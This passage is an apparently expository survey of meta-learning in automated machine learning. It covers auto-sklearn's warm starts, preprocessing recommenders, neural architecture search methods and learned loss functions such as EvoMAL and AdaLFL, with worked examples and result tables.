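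Narrowing auto-sklearn's original range of options by hand had an even larger effect. The researchers removed the step that transforms or selects columns and kept only algorithms that train in repeated steps, so that a partly trained model could still make predictions. The nearest-dataset method's normalised error after ten minutes fell from 16.21 to 5.29. Much of the difference came from a few large datasets on which the original system's suggested pipelines ran out of time or memory.

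Auto-sklearn 2.0 still uses two meta-features, the numbers of rows and columns, to choose a policy for evaluating pipelines and dividing the available time among them. Choosing the policy this way made little difference compared with always using the one that had worked best on past datasets: the error was 3.58 instead of 3.69 after ten minutes, and 2.47 instead of 2.44 after an hour. Choosing a policy at random gave 8.32 and 6.18, so experience with past datasets was valuable even though adapting to the individual dataset hardly helped. The best policy for each dataset would have given 2.33 and 1.22, so the selector left room for improvement.

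### Which preprocessing steps can a system recommend?

Some preprocessing steps make a table's columns usable or comparable. Imputation fills in missing values, encoding turns categories into numbers, and scaling adjusts the range of each column. Other steps select the most informative columns or combine columns into new ones. Principal component analysis (PCA), for instance, replaces many columns with a few weighted sums of them.

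The choice of preprocessing can matter a great deal on some datasets and little on others. In their 2015 experiments, Feurer and colleagues fixed one method for selecting or transforming columns at a time and searched over the rest of the pipeline. On the pc4 dataset, the error was 15.8% with no such method, 11.9% when the pipeline selected the most informative columns, and 17.2% with PCA. On another dataset, every method that worked at all had an error between 16.8% and 17.9%.

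Preprocessing can reduce accuracy if it isn't chosen carefully. *Preprocessor Selection for Machine Learning Pipelines* (2018) draws on more than 10,000 experiments in which preprocessing tended to reduce accuracy, although the most accurate pipelines were far more likely to include it. In *PRESISTANT*, Bilalli, Abelló and colleagues (2018) applied common preprocessing steps to 569 datasets, trained five kinds of classifier, and found that overall the steps helped, hurt and made no difference about equally often.

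Bilalli and colleagues then trained a system to predict these effects. It applies a candidate step to the new dataset, measures how the meta-features change, and predicts whether accuracy will rise, fall or stay the same. This takes much less computation than training the classifier after every possible step. In a test that left out steps without any effect, the system was right 63% of the time, averaged over all the steps it considered. This is a modest gain over guessing, which would be right about half the time. Its top suggestion was right 71% of the time.

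The evidence is stronger for scaling. The choice of scaling method hardly affects models built from decision trees, which only compare values within a column, but it can have a large effect on support vector machines and neural networks. In tests on 300 datasets, a system that used meta-features to choose among five scaling methods significantly improved 10 of 12 classifiers compared with using any one method for every dataset.

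There are far fewer records of imputation and encoding to learn from. Of the 22,298 pipelines that Maia and colleagues examined on OpenML, only 3.9% recorded an imputation step and 3.6% an encoding step. Many researchers probably prepare their data on their own computers and never record how. Even the scaling records are uneven, with one method appearing about a million times and another fewer than ten times, always on the same dataset.

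Maia and colleagues ran 9,408 pipelines on each of 300 datasets, covering every combination of the chosen imputation, encoding, scaling, column-changing and classification methods. For one type of support vector machine, they compared their best pipelines with the best recorded on OpenML, using 192 datasets found in both collections. The average accuracy was 0.840 for their pipelines and 0.735 for OpenML's. Both figures come from picking the best pipeline after seeing the results, so they indicate how much a good recommender might gain, not what a trained one has achieved. Their collection includes only one imputation method, so a system could learn from it whether to impute missing values this way, but not which imputation method to use.

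### Cutting down the search

Past results can also rule options out. In *Dynamic Design of Machine Learning Pipelines via Metalearning*, Alcobaça and de Carvalho (2025) trained a model to predict how well each combination of a classifier and a method for changing the columns would do on a new dataset. There are 208 combinations, made from 16 classifiers and 13 such methods, one of which leaves the columns unchanged. The system searches only the combinations with the best predicted performance. The pipeline applies imputation, encoding and scaling where necessary, so they are not part of the choice.

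They learned from 157 datasets and tested on 40 others, using random search. Keeping the top 5% of combinations left an average of 4.3 classifiers and 4.8 column-changing methods. This reduced search took about 89% less computing time than the full one, and after ten hours the quality of their results did not differ significantly. Keeping only the top 1% took about 98% less computing time and gave the best results in the first ten minutes, but after ten hours it was significantly worse than the full search, which by then had found good pipelines that the 1% cutoff excluded.

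The saving was smaller when Alcobaça and de Carvalho added the method to auto-sklearn, which already had a warm start. They kept the top 10% of combinations, which left about half of the options. With an hour per run, the reduced version was significantly better on three of the 40 datasets and significantly worse on five. Most of the losses were small, but on one dataset the F1 score, a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.999 to 0.766. A system that excludes options can fail badly on an unusual dataset even if its average barely changes. They had also hoped that a smaller search would reduce overfitting, but found no evidence that it did.

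### Transferring knowledge about hyperparameters

A warm start passes on only the best pipelines from earlier searches. The many poor trials are also informative, because they show how each hyperparameter affects results. Few-shot Bayesian optimisation trains its statistical model, called the surrogate, on all the earlier trials. The surrogate should then need only a few trials on the new dataset to make useful predictions.

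A Gaussian process, the usual surrogate, relies on a kernel, a function that measures how similar two settings are. If two settings are very similar, the process expects them to have nearly the same score. A deep kernel passes each setting $x$ through a neural network $\phi_\omega$ before measuring the distance:

$$k(x,x')=\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\phi_\omega(x)-\phi_\omega(x')\rVert^{2}\right)$$

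The outer loop adjusts the network's weights $\omega$ so that the Gaussian process assigns a high probability to the scores from many earlier searches. The network thus learns which differences between settings matter.

Suppose a search covers learning rates between 0 and 1, and the first trial uses a rate of 0.001 and scores 10 points below average. A simple kernel that measures distance in units of 0.1 puts the rates 0.001 and 0.01 just 0.09 units apart, which gives a similarity of 0.996. The surrogate therefore predicts that 0.01 will also score about 10 points below average, with hardly any uncertainty, and the search will avoid it. But in earlier searches, a tenfold change in the learning rate often changed the score a lot. A network trained on those searches might place the two rates one unit apart, for a similarity of 0.61. The prediction is then about 6 points below average with much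 more uncertainty, so 0.01 is still worth trying. Engineers make the same correction by hand when they search learning rates on a logarithmic scale.

OptFormer, which Google researchers introduced in 2022, replaces the Gaussian process with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. It is trained on written records of past tuning runs. Each record describes the available settings and then lists the trials in order with their scores. By learning to continue these records, the network learns to propose the next setting and to predict its score.

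If the new dataset responds differently from the old ones, the first few suggestions from any inherited surrogate may be worse than those from an untrained one. The results of new trials can gradually correct the inherited surrogate.

### Choosing a pretrained model

Engineers who work with images or text often fine-tune a pretrained network, which means training it further on their own data. They have to choose both the network and the fine-tuning hyperparameters. Ferreira (2025), in *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning*, notes that the website Hugging Face hosted over 500,000 pretrained models, including about 14,500 for classifying images. A popular software library offers around 700 image classifiers. Even after excluding every classifier that is less accurate than another of the same size or smaller, 24 remain.

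Ferreira's thesis treats the pretrained model and its fine-tuning settings as a single pipeline and uses results from earlier tasks to choose it. A zero-shot surrogate recommends a pipeline for a new dataset without any trials on it, while a few-shot surrogate also uses the results of a few trials. Ferreira first developed these methods for images and later extended them to fine-tuning language models. On datasets outside the training collection, the recommended pipelines could outperform the common approach of fine-tuning one large general-purpose model. Experience from earlier tasks is especially valuable here because a single trial can take hours on expensive hardware.

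### Would good defaults do just as well?

A system that relies on meta-features will learn little about which pipelines suit a dataset if the meta-features describe it poorly. *An experimental survey and Perspective View on Meta-Learning for Automated Algorithms Selection* (2025) treats their quality as crucial to the whole approach. In the experiments by Alcobaça and de Carvalho, statistics on how well each classifier and column-changing method had done in the past were more useful inputs than any group of ordinary meta-features, which describe the new dataset. Predictions were best when the model had both.

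The number of past datasets is also small. The systems above learned from between 140 and 569 datasets, with few of some kinds. Alcobaça and de Carvalho point to a shortage of datasets with many classes, and of datasets with both many rows and many columns. A larger collection would help, but a system can also check whether a new dataset is unlike those it learned from. Auto-sklearn 2.0 falls back on the way of evaluating pipelines that needs the least computation if a new dataset has more rows or columns than any in its collection, or an unfamiliar combination of the two. Without this rule, its normalised error after an hour was 5.43 instead of 2.47, mostly because of a few huge datasets.

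An engineer might also do nearly as well with a good standard method and no meta-learning. Alcobaça and de Carvalho compared their version of auto-sklearn with a tuned random forest, which combines many decision trees, without a column-changing step. Auto-sklearn was significantly better on 21 of the 40 datasets and not significantly different on the other 19. Auto-sklearn 2.0 did better, with a lower error than a tuned random forest on 36 of 39 datasets. It also beat H2O AutoML, which relies on random search and expert knowledge, on 26 datasets and lost on 13, but this advantage fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

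However, past datasets are a good source of defaults. The first pipeline in a portfolio is the best single default for the datasets used to build it, and the later ones cover cases where the first does badly. Trying such a portfolio would take the pump engineer 32 training runs, and she wouldn't have to judge which earlier datasets resemble hers.

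## Can the structure of a neural network be learned from many tasks?

Auto-sklearn chooses among 15 ready-made algorithms. A neural network offers many more choices, because its layers can be of many kinds and can connect in many ways. For example, a small block with six connections, each carrying one of five operations, has $5^6=15{,}625$ possible designs. An operation might be a convolution, which slides a small filter across an image, or no connection at all. Neural architecture search automates the choice among such designs.

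The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) divides architecture search methods into three parts. The search space is the set of networks that a method can consider. To keep it manageable, researchers often search for one small block, called a cell, and stack copies of it to make the full network. The search strategy picks the next candidate, and performance estimation scores it. The most reliable score comes from training the candidate in full and testing it on held-out data, but this takes so long that many methods train each candidate only briefly or let candidates share weights. Some use zero-cost proxies, which are scores computed from an untrained network.

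### Searching on one task

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) uses one network to design another. The controller, a recurrent network, outputs the description of a new network piece by piece. A program trains the new network and measures its accuracy on validation data. Reinforcement learning uses that accuracy as a reward, making the controller more likely to repeat choices that led to accurate networks. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the best network had an error of 3.65%, 0.09 percentage points lower than the previous best network of a similar design. On a language-modelling benchmark, a recurrent cell found this way lowered the record perplexity by 3.6, to 62.4.

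The search required an enormous amount of computation. A later survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), reports that it used 800 graphics processors (GPUs) for two weeks, or 11,200 GPU-days. *Efficient Visual Recognition with Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports twice as much, 22,400 GPU-days, and says later methods needed as few as four GPU-days.

Much of the saving came from replacing trials with gradients. A choice between two operations has no slope to follow, so *DARTS* (2018) (differentiable architecture search) replaces it with a mixture. During the search, each connection applies all the candidate operations at once and adds up their outputs:

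$$\bar{o}(x)=\sum_{o\in\mathcal{O}}\frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o'\in\mathcal{O}}\exp(\alpha_{o'})}\;o(x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of candidate operations, and $\alpha_o$ is an adjustable number for operation $o$. The fraction turns these numbers into shares that add up to one. If three operations have $\alpha$ values of 1, 0.5 and 0, their shares are about 51%, 31% and 19%. The output changes smoothly with $\alpha$, so the search can use gradient descent.

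The values of $\alpha$ are meta-parameters, and DARTS sets them by the two-level objective. In practice, it alternates between a step on the weights, using training data, and a step on $\alpha$, using validation data. *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) points out that this approximates a full inner loop by a single gradient step, which is a very short horizon.

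At the end of the search, DARTS keeps the operation with the largest share and deletes the others. In the example, this removes about half of the connection's output, so the weights in later layers no longer fit their input. Elsken, Staffler and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning of Neural Architectures for Few-Shot Learning*, cite a case where this lowered accuracy from 88% to 56%. The smaller network therefore needs retraining.

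DARTS has an inner and an outer loop, but both use the same dataset. A search on a second dataset starts from scratch.

### How much does the search contribute?

*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) cast doubt on many early results by comparing search methods with a simple baseline. The baseline picked networks at random from the usual search spaces and stopped training the poor ones early. It did at least as well as ENAS, then a leading search method, on both CIFAR-10 and the language benchmark that Zoph and Le had used. A version of random search in which candidates shared weights did better still, and it set a record for architecture search on the language benchmark.

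Random search can do this well only if the space contains many good networks. *Revisiting Neural Architecture Search* (2020) argues that researchers design the spaces this way, building them from successful human-made networks and shaping the cells so that any combination will work. *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021) similarly describes architecture search as exploring a small neighbourhood around manual designs, and concludes that the search does not greatly reduce the need for manual designs.

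Newer measurements show that the importance of the search varies widely. Satria, Sunaryono and colleagues (2026), in *QuaNAS*, briefly trained every network in large pools of candidates for 12 datasets. For handwritten letters and digits, the best of 600 networks was only about one percentage point more accurate than the median one. For predicting credit defaults, the gap was 0.6 points. But it was about 15 points for sorting newsgroup posts by topic and 14 for a chess problem. In the first two cases, an engineer who picked a network at random from the space would lose little, and most of the credit belongs to the people who designed the space. (Language-model agents that write new architectures as code are less tied to a fixed list of options, as in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (2025).)

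### An architecture that adapts in a few steps

Few-shot tasks are a poor fit for DARTS, because five labelled images are far too few to support a search from scratch. Elsken and colleagues' method, MetaNAS, instead learns a starting architecture, together with starting weights, from many earlier tasks. Meta-training works as follows:

1. Start with shared weights and shared values of $\alpha$.
2. Draw several tasks. For each one, copy the shared values and take a few gradient steps on its support set, changing the weights and $\alpha$ together.
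3. Move the shared values towards the values that the individual tasks reached, and repeat.

For the architecture, the third step is

$$\alpha_{meta}\leftarrow\alpha_{meta}+\lambda\sum_{i}\left(\alpha^{*}_{i}-\alpha_{meta}\right)$$

where $\alpha^{*}_{i}$ is the value reached on task $i$ and $\lambda$ is a step size. If the shared value for one operation is 0, three tasks reach 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the new shared value is 0.18. The next task starts with a slight preference for that operation. The rule comes from Reptile, an earlier method that learns only starting weights.

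On a new task, MetaNAS takes the same few gradient steps and then cuts the mixture down to a single network. Retraining after the cut would be impractical with hundreds of small tasks, so Elsken and colleagues make the cut gradual. They divide every $\alpha$ by a temperature that falls towards zero during the task. At a temperature of 0.1, $\alpha$ values of 1, 0.5 and 0 give the first operation a share of 99.3%, compared with 51% at a temperature of 1. The weights therefore adjust to the loss of the other operations before the program deletes them.

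Elsken and colleagues compared three architectures of similar size, all trained with Reptile, so that differences in accuracy would come from the architecture. AutoMeta, an earlier system, searches for one architecture to use on every task. MiniImagenet contains photographs, and Omniglot contains handwritten characters. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Architecture | MiniImagenet, 5-way 1-shot | MiniImagenet, 5-way 5-shot | Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot |
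|---|---|---|---|
| Reptile's original network | 48.2 | 67.0 | 89.3 |
| AutoMeta | 50.5 | 68.5 | 95.6 |
| MetaNAS | 54.9 | 71.1 | 94.4 |

MetaNAS needed about a week on one GPU, while AutoMeta's search took on the order of 100 GPU-days.

The experiments give less support to the idea that each task needs its own architecture. Adapting the architecture to each task typically produced only a few different networks, and Elsken and colleagues concluded that these benchmarks did not require much adaptation. Their best result, 63.1% accuracy on the 1-shot MiniImagenet tasks, came from an enlarged and retrained version of the most common architecture, used unchanged on every task. It was a record at the time, beating a network with more than 30 times as many weights. Most of the benefit seems to have come from finding one good structure for the whole task distribution.

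### Generating a network from a dataset

MetaD2A, which Lee, Hyung and Hwang introduced in 2021, is an amortised method that predicts an architecture directly instead of searching for one. An encoder network turns the new dataset into a list of numbers, which a decoder network uses to generate candidate architectures. A third network predicts how well each candidate will perform, and the system trains the most promising ones.

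*Learn to Explore* (2025) follows MetaD2A's test procedure. Meta-training uses subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the architectures come from NAS-Bench-201, a benchmark with 15,625 possible cells. The tests use six other image datasets, including ones of house numbers, aircraft and pets. MetaD2A evaluates its candidates in the order it predicted at the start, so it never corrects a poor prediction. *Learn to Explore* instead uses a surrogate learned from earlier tasks and updates it after each trial, much as few-shot Bayesian optimisation does for hyperparameters.

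However, NAS-Bench-201 makes transfer look easier than it usually is. Satria and colleagues compared the rankings of its 15,625 cells on its three datasets, all of small photographs. The rank correlations were between 0.81 and 0.85, so more than nine out of ten pairs of cells are in the same order on any two of the datasets. When they gave several simple transfer methods the results from two datasets, two of the methods found the best cell for the third, or one nearly as good, within one to three trials. A generator could therefore do well on this benchmark by learning a single ranking that suits most photographs, without learning how the right architecture depends on the data.

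### Choosing networks for time series

If the pump engineer has continuous sensor recordings instead of a table, she has many published time-series networks to choose from. Moeini, Vox and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Architecture and Hyperparameter Selection Through Meta-Learning on Time Series*, used earlier tuning runs to choose among 20 of them, including transformers, convolutional networks and recurrent networks. For these runs, they tuned each architecture on each dataset with 128 trials of HEBO, a Bayesian optimisation method that won a competition in 2020.

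They then trained a surrogate on the records to predict a score from a dataset's meta-features and an encoded description of an architecture and its hyperparameters. The training loss penalises errors in the predicted score and pairs of candidates that the surrogate ranks in the wrong order.

For a new dataset, the system picks the architecture using the nearest-dataset method that auto-sklearn 2.0 dropped. It uses the surrogate only to choose the hyperparameters. The surrogate predicts a score for every point on a grid of settings, and the system recommends the top five.

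Moeini and colleagues tested the system on each dataset in turn, using a surrogate trained without it, and compared the recommendations with HEBO's results. These are the mean squared errors for the eight forecasting datasets (lower is better):

| Dataset | HEBO | Meta-learned choice | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2 | 0.410 | 0.268 | −34.6% |
| ETTm2 | 0.238 | 0.162 | −32.0% |
| Exchange | 0.109 | 0.076 | −30.3% |
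| Traffic | 0.558 | 0.439 | −21.3% |
| Electricity | 0.134 | 0.140 | +4.6% |
| ETTh1 | 0.309 | 0.345 | +11.7% |
| Weather | 0.105 | 0.144 | +37.3% |
| ETTm1 | 0.210 | 0.293 | +39.1% |

In forecasting, the abstract highlights gains of up to 34% on four datasets, but the losses on the other four were just as large. In classification, the meta-learned choice was more accurate on 36 of 73 datasets, tied on 5 and less accurate on 32. The largest gain, 60%, was on a dataset of speech sounds, where accuracy rose from 16.0% to 25.6%. Of the 28 datasets with several variables, 16 improved by an average of 12.3% and 12 got worse by an average of 4.8%. Of the 45 with a single variable, 20 improved by an average of 2.5% and 20 got worse by an average of 3.6%. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant for either forecasting or classification.

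The system's clear advantage is speed. It took on average 5% of HEBO's time for forecasting and 10% for classification. Those figures leave out the roughly 200 GPU-days needed to build the collection of past results, so building it makes sense only for someone who will use the system on many datasets. The engineer couldn't tell in advance whether her recordings would be more like ETTh2 or ETTm1, so she would be wise to treat the recommendation as a starting point and spend some of the time saved on further tuning.

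### Reusing earlier searches

Two papers from October 2026 examine how a team can reuse its own past searches. In the first, Satria and colleagues estimate how much each design option, such as a larger filter or an extra layer, raised or lowered a network's rank in each earlier search, and average these effects. The sum of the effects of a network's options predicts its rank on a new dataset before any training. The search starts with the network predicted to rank best, and a Gaussian process corrects the predictions after every trial. Zero-cost proxies also contribute to the predictions but made little difference on average.

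The researchers fixed the method in advance and ran it once on their 12 datasets: four of images, two of time series, three of text and three of tables. For each dataset, they could draw on between 6 and 15 earlier searches, and they allowed 100 short training runs per search. Each score below is the gap between the best network found so far and the best one available, averaged over the search and scaled so that the median network's gap is 1.

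| Method | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Random search | 0.224 |
| Best of five main competitors, all starting from scratch | 0.155 |
| Gaussian process without earlier searches | 0.130 |
| Ranking from the nearest earlier dataset, with no feedback | 0.108 |
| QuaNAS | 0.058 |
| A separate surrogate for each earlier search | 0.058 |

Every method that used earlier searches did better on average than every method that did not. The last method in the table dates from 2018 and was as good as the new one, so using earlier searches mattered more than exactly how they were used. The network that QuaNAS predicted to be best before any trial on the new dataset matched or beat a standard reference network on 9 of the 12 datasets after full training. But most of the benefit is again speed, since after 50 trials, four methods that started from scratch had found networks on average only 0.16 to 0.64 percentage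 points less accurate than QuaNAS's final choice.

The estimated effects also show which design choices carry over. In the search space for images and time series, adding depth and using larger filters in the late stages tended to help. In that space and the one for text, about 80% of earlier searches agreed on whether an option helped or hurt. For tables, only 65% agreed, and some of the largest effects changed direction from one dataset to another.

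In the second paper, *Searching with Sparse Histories*, Xu and Yu (2026) study seven vision tasks that all use the same photographs, including recognising objects, reconstructing the image and estimating the layout of a room. One of their search spaces has 3,256 networks. They allowed 50 trials on a new task and recorded the rank of the best network found. With complete results for the other tasks, trying each task's best networks first led to an average rank of 11. Trying the networks with the best average over all tasks led to a rank of 90.5, worse than random search's 68. As with auto-sklearn's portfolios, starting with a varied set of networks that each did very well on a particular task worked better than starting with networks that did well on average.

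Real teams have only partial records, so Xu and Yu then kept just 50 random results from each earlier task. The specialist approach's average rank worsened to 24. Their method, SHINE, fills in the missing results with predictions and trains a ranking network on the past results and zero-cost proxies. It reached an average rank of 4.2.

Results from past tasks can mislead the ranking network. In room layout, for example, networks that do well on the other tasks tend to do badly. A version of the ranking network that learned only from past results ended at an average rank of 74 on this task, compared with 23 for a version that used only proxies and 15.5 for the combination. In the second search space, which has 4,096 networks, SHINE without any pretraining had a better average rank (14) than the full method (18). Xu and Yu present SHINE mainly as protection against severe failures, and their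 results support that better than a claim of higher average quality.

Tasks far from image recognition are a harder test. The NAS-Bench-360 benchmark was built around such tasks, with data such as images projected onto a sphere and satellite time series. According to Satria and colleagues, it showed that search methods developed on images rarely beat expert-designed networks on other kinds of data. Some of their own results are more encouraging. Their search found networks that matched or beat the reference models on both time-series datasets and all three tabular datasets, although the researchers did not fully tune the reference models.

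On two of the three text datasets, however, their networks were 3.4 and 4.2 percentage points less accurate than fastText, a very simple model that averages word representations. The search space included similarly simple networks, but they learn slowly at first, so the best of them ranked only 166th and 282nd out of 600 after the short training runs used for scoring. More experience from earlier searches would not have corrected this, because those searches scored networks the same way.

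Both methods also require the earlier searches to use the same search space as the new one. If the engineer adds a new kind of layer, she has no record of how it performs and must run new trials.

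## Can the loss function be learned?

An architecture search usually trains all its networks on one loss that people chose in advance. The best loss for training a model may differ from the measure people use to judge the model, which makes the choice harder.

The pump engineer cares about how many failures she catches and how many false alarms she raises. She can't train a network on those counts directly with gradient descent, because a small change in the weights usually leaves them the same. Suppose such a change raises the predicted chance of failure for a failing pump from 30% to 31%. If she sends out a crew only above 50%, she still misses this failure, so the gradient is zero. Classifiers therefore usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. In this example, it falls from 1.20 to 1.17.

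Even a measure with a good slope can be a poor training loss. Suppose a pump's true wear is 3, and five gauges read 3, 3, 3, 3 and 13 because one is faulty. The average, 5, minimizes squared error on these readings, while the median, 3, minimizes absolute error. So an engineer who wants a small squared error from the true wear would do better here to train on absolute error. Which loss is better depends on how often gauges fail and how badly, and an outer loop could learn which to use from earlier stations.

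### Training a loss with gradients

Bechtle, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Learning via Learned Loss*, replace the usual formula with a small neural network. This loss network, $\mathcal{M}_\phi$, takes a prediction and the right answer and outputs a single number. Its weights $\phi$ are the meta-parameters. A model $f_\theta$ takes an ordinary training step on that number, with learning rate $\alpha$:

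$$\theta_{new}=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{M}_\phi(y,f_\theta(x))$$

A standard loss that people choose, called the task loss, then scores the updated model. If $S$ is that score, the outer loop changes the loss network to lower it, with its own learning rate $\eta$:

$$\phi\leftarrow\phi-\eta\,\frac{dS}{d\phi}$$

The task loss does not contain $\phi$, but the updated weights depend on it, so the chain rule connects them. If $\hat{y}$ is the updated model's prediction, then

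$$\frac{dS}{d\phi}=\frac{\partial S}{\partial\hat{y}}\;\frac{\partial\hat{y}}{\partial\theta_{new}}\;\frac{\partial\theta_{new}}{\partial\phi}$$

The three factors measure how the score responds to the predictions, how the predictions respond to the model's weights, and how those weights respond to the loss network.

For example, suppose a model's only weight $\theta$ is also its prediction. The right answer is 3, the weight starts at 1, and the candidate loss is $\phi(\theta-3)^2$ with $\phi=1$. At a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves the weight to 1.4. With squared error as the task loss, the score is $(1.4-3)^2=2.56$. The score's slope with respect to the weight is $-3.2$, and the new weight rises by 0.4 for each unit of $\phi$, so the hypergradient is $-3.2 \times 0.4 = -1.28$. An outer step of size 0.5 raises $\phi$ to 1.64. Training again from 1 then moves the weight to 1.656, and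 the score improves to 1.81.

In this example, raising $\phi$ to 1.64 had the same effect as raising the learning rate to 0.164. A learned loss can therefore look good only because the original learning rate was too low. To have an effect that changing the learning rate can't, the loss has to change shape as well, for instance by rising less steeply for large errors.

Bechtle and colleagues used loss networks with two hidden layers of 40 units. They found that updating the loss network after every step of the model's training worked better in practice than updating it after several. At meta-testing, a new model trains on the finished loss network instead of the task loss. The loss network takes only predictions and answers as input, so it can also train models with a different architecture.

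The task loss can include information that will not be available when new models are trained with the learned loss. In one regression experiment, Bechtle and colleagues added the distance between the model's weights and the best possible weights for the task. This helped produce a learned loss without the local minima where gradient descent can get stuck. In reinforcement learning, they added rewards for exploring, or demonstrations by an expert. New models could then benefit from this information through the learned loss, without being given any demonstrations.

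### Searching for a readable formula

A loss network is hard to inspect, and its designers have to fix its size in advance. Raymond, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Symbolic Model-Agnostic Loss Functions via Meta-Learning*, search for a short formula instead. Their method, EvoMAL, uses genetic programming, which breeds formulas in much the same way as a farmer breeds animals:

1. Generate 25 random formulas from the prediction, the right answer, the constants 1 and −1, and eight operations such as addition, squaring and the logarithm.
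2. Give each formula adjustable coefficients, and tune these with the gradient method of Bechtle and colleagues.
3. Train a model with each formula for 500 steps and record its error rate.
4. Make 25 new formulas, mostly by combining parts of good ones or changing parts at random, and repeat up to 50 times.

Often, more than half of the early formulas left out the prediction or the right answer, so the program repairs them by inserting both. It also skips formulas it has already tried and those that cannot improve predictions even when it adjusts the predictions directly, without a network. As a result, it trains a model with only about a quarter of the formulas in each round.

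Tuning the coefficients with gradients makes the search practical. An earlier method tuned them with a second evolutionary search and needed about 171 GPU-days for a small network on CIFAR-10, while EvoMAL needed 1.7 on average. The finished formulas have about 30 coefficients, compared with 2,650 weights in a typical loss network.

### Do learned losses produce better models?

The most striking results come from a conference paper on the same method. Raymond, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Efficient Local Search for Genetic Programming Based Loss Function Learning*, learned losses on some classes of a dataset and used them to train models on other classes. These are the error rates on the new tasks, in percent:

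| Loss | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | Nationality of surnames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2.6 | 3.4 | 20.3 |
| Evolved formula, untuned | 2.7 | 4.1 | 17.1 |
| Loss network | 1.5 | 1.5 | 16.1 |
| EvoMAL | 0.5 | 0.06 | 9.2 |

An error of 0.06% on photographs is too low to be a normal test result for a small network. In the group's later work, larger networks had test errors between about 7% and 12%, though they sorted the photographs into all ten classes instead of five. The published procedure trains and scores networks on the same examples, so the table probably shows how quickly each loss lets a network fit a dataset, which is a weaker result than accuracy on new images.

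All the models also used a fixed learning rate of 0.001, which favours learned losses if that rate is too low for cross-entropy. The journal article tested this by training one CIFAR-10 network at a range of learning rates. At low rates, EvoMAL's lead over cross-entropy was artificially large because the learned formula made up for the small steps. Near the best rate, the lead was smaller but still consistent, so the low rate explained only part of the benefit, at least for that network.

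Raymond and colleagues found large gains very hard to obtain when the baselines were carefully tuned. Earlier researchers had reported improvements of up to five percentage points, and the article attributes some of that to accidental tuning of the training process. EvoMAL still outperformed the standard loss on most combinations of dataset and network, but it did worse on one small housing dataset and with one network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

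Those comparisons tested each loss on the same dataset it was learned from. In a harder test, the researchers used losses learned on CIFAR-10 to train models on CIFAR-100. EvoMAL's formulas transferred with some success, while loss networks often failed to transfer. But for two older architectures, AlexNet and VGG-16, every learned loss did worse than cross-entropy on CIFAR-100, despite large gains on CIFAR-10. Raymond and colleagues suspect meta-overfitting, which would not be surprising given that the losses were learned from a single task.

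### What do the learned formulas look like?

Many of EvoMAL's formulas resemble losses that people had already invented. For regression, they often take the square root of large errors or cap the size of the right answer, which limits the influence of outliers such as the faulty gauge's reading of 13. Some classification formulas are close to cross-entropy, and others resemble focal loss, which gives little weight to examples the model already classifies correctly and confidently. The more complicated formulas usually performed worse than the simple ones.

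The oddest classification formulas penalise a model for being too sure of a right answer. Raymond and colleagues showed that this amounts to a form of label smoothing, a standard technique that replaces a target probability of 100% with something lower. With two classes and a target of 90%, the smoothed loss for a probability $p$ on the right class is

$$-0.9\ln p-0.1\ln(1-p)$$

With label smoothing, the loss is 0.69 at $p=0.5$, falls to its minimum of 0.33 at $p=0.9$, then rises to 0.47 at $p=0.99$. Training therefore doesn't push the weights to extremes to make predictions more certain, which tends to help on new examples. The learned formulas fall and rise in the same way, although nobody had put label smoothing into the search. The finding later inspired a hand-written loss, sparse label smoothing regularisation, that is faster and needs less memory than ordinary label smoothing. So an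 outer loop can also produce ideas that people then simplify.

Researchers have also suggested that learned losses lead to flatter minima, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, but the evidence is mixed. EvoMAL led to a flatter minimum than cross-entropy with one network but a sharper one with AlexNet, where it also improved accuracy.

### Losses that change during training

A loss network is likely to suffer from short-horizon bias if the outer loop scores it after a single training step. EvoMAL is less prone to this because it selects formulas after 500 steps, and preliminary experiments showed little bias. But formulas that scored much better after 500 steps sometimes gave only marginally better models after full training.

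*Meta-Learning Adaptive Loss Functions* (Raymond, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces AdaLFL, a method that updates the loss function during training so that one loss doesn't have to suit the whole run. AdaLFL starts with a loss network trained in advance and adjusts it after every step of the model's training, using the task loss on a separate batch of examples. It never resets the model's weights, so the loss adapts to the current stage of training.

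They compared AdaLFL with the standard loss, with a fixed loss network and with Meta-LR, a method that adjusts only the learning rate in the same step-by-step way. These are test error rates in percent for six of the twelve combinations they tried, averaged over ten runs:

| Dataset and network | Standard loss | Fixed loss network | Meta-LR | AdaLFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, LeNet-5 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
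| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 10.36 | 10.24 | 9.66 | 9.03 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8.71 | 8.83 | 8.66 | 7.88 |
| CIFAR-10, AllCNN-C | 10.30 | 10.15 | 6.72 | 8.35 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 30.46 | 31.08 | 22.88 | 26.68 |
| House numbers, WideResNet | 5.12 | 5.00 | 3.67 | 4.41 |

AdaLFL beat the standard loss and the fixed loss network in all twelve cases. Giving the fixed loss network a longer horizon, with 20 training steps before each adjustment instead of one, reduced its error on AllCNN-C only from 10.15% to 9.74%, still higher than AdaLFL's.

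AdaLFL beats Meta-LR on nine combinations and loses to it on three, in one case by 3.8 percentage points. Raymond and colleagues suggest that the fixed learning rates they took from earlier work were poor choices for those three. An earlier version of the paper, *Online Loss Function Learning* (2023), left Meta-LR out of its main results, so AdaLFL came first everywhere. None of the models in this comparison used a preset learning-rate schedule, although engineers commonly use one, so a good schedule might remove some of AdaLFL's advantage over the standard loss.

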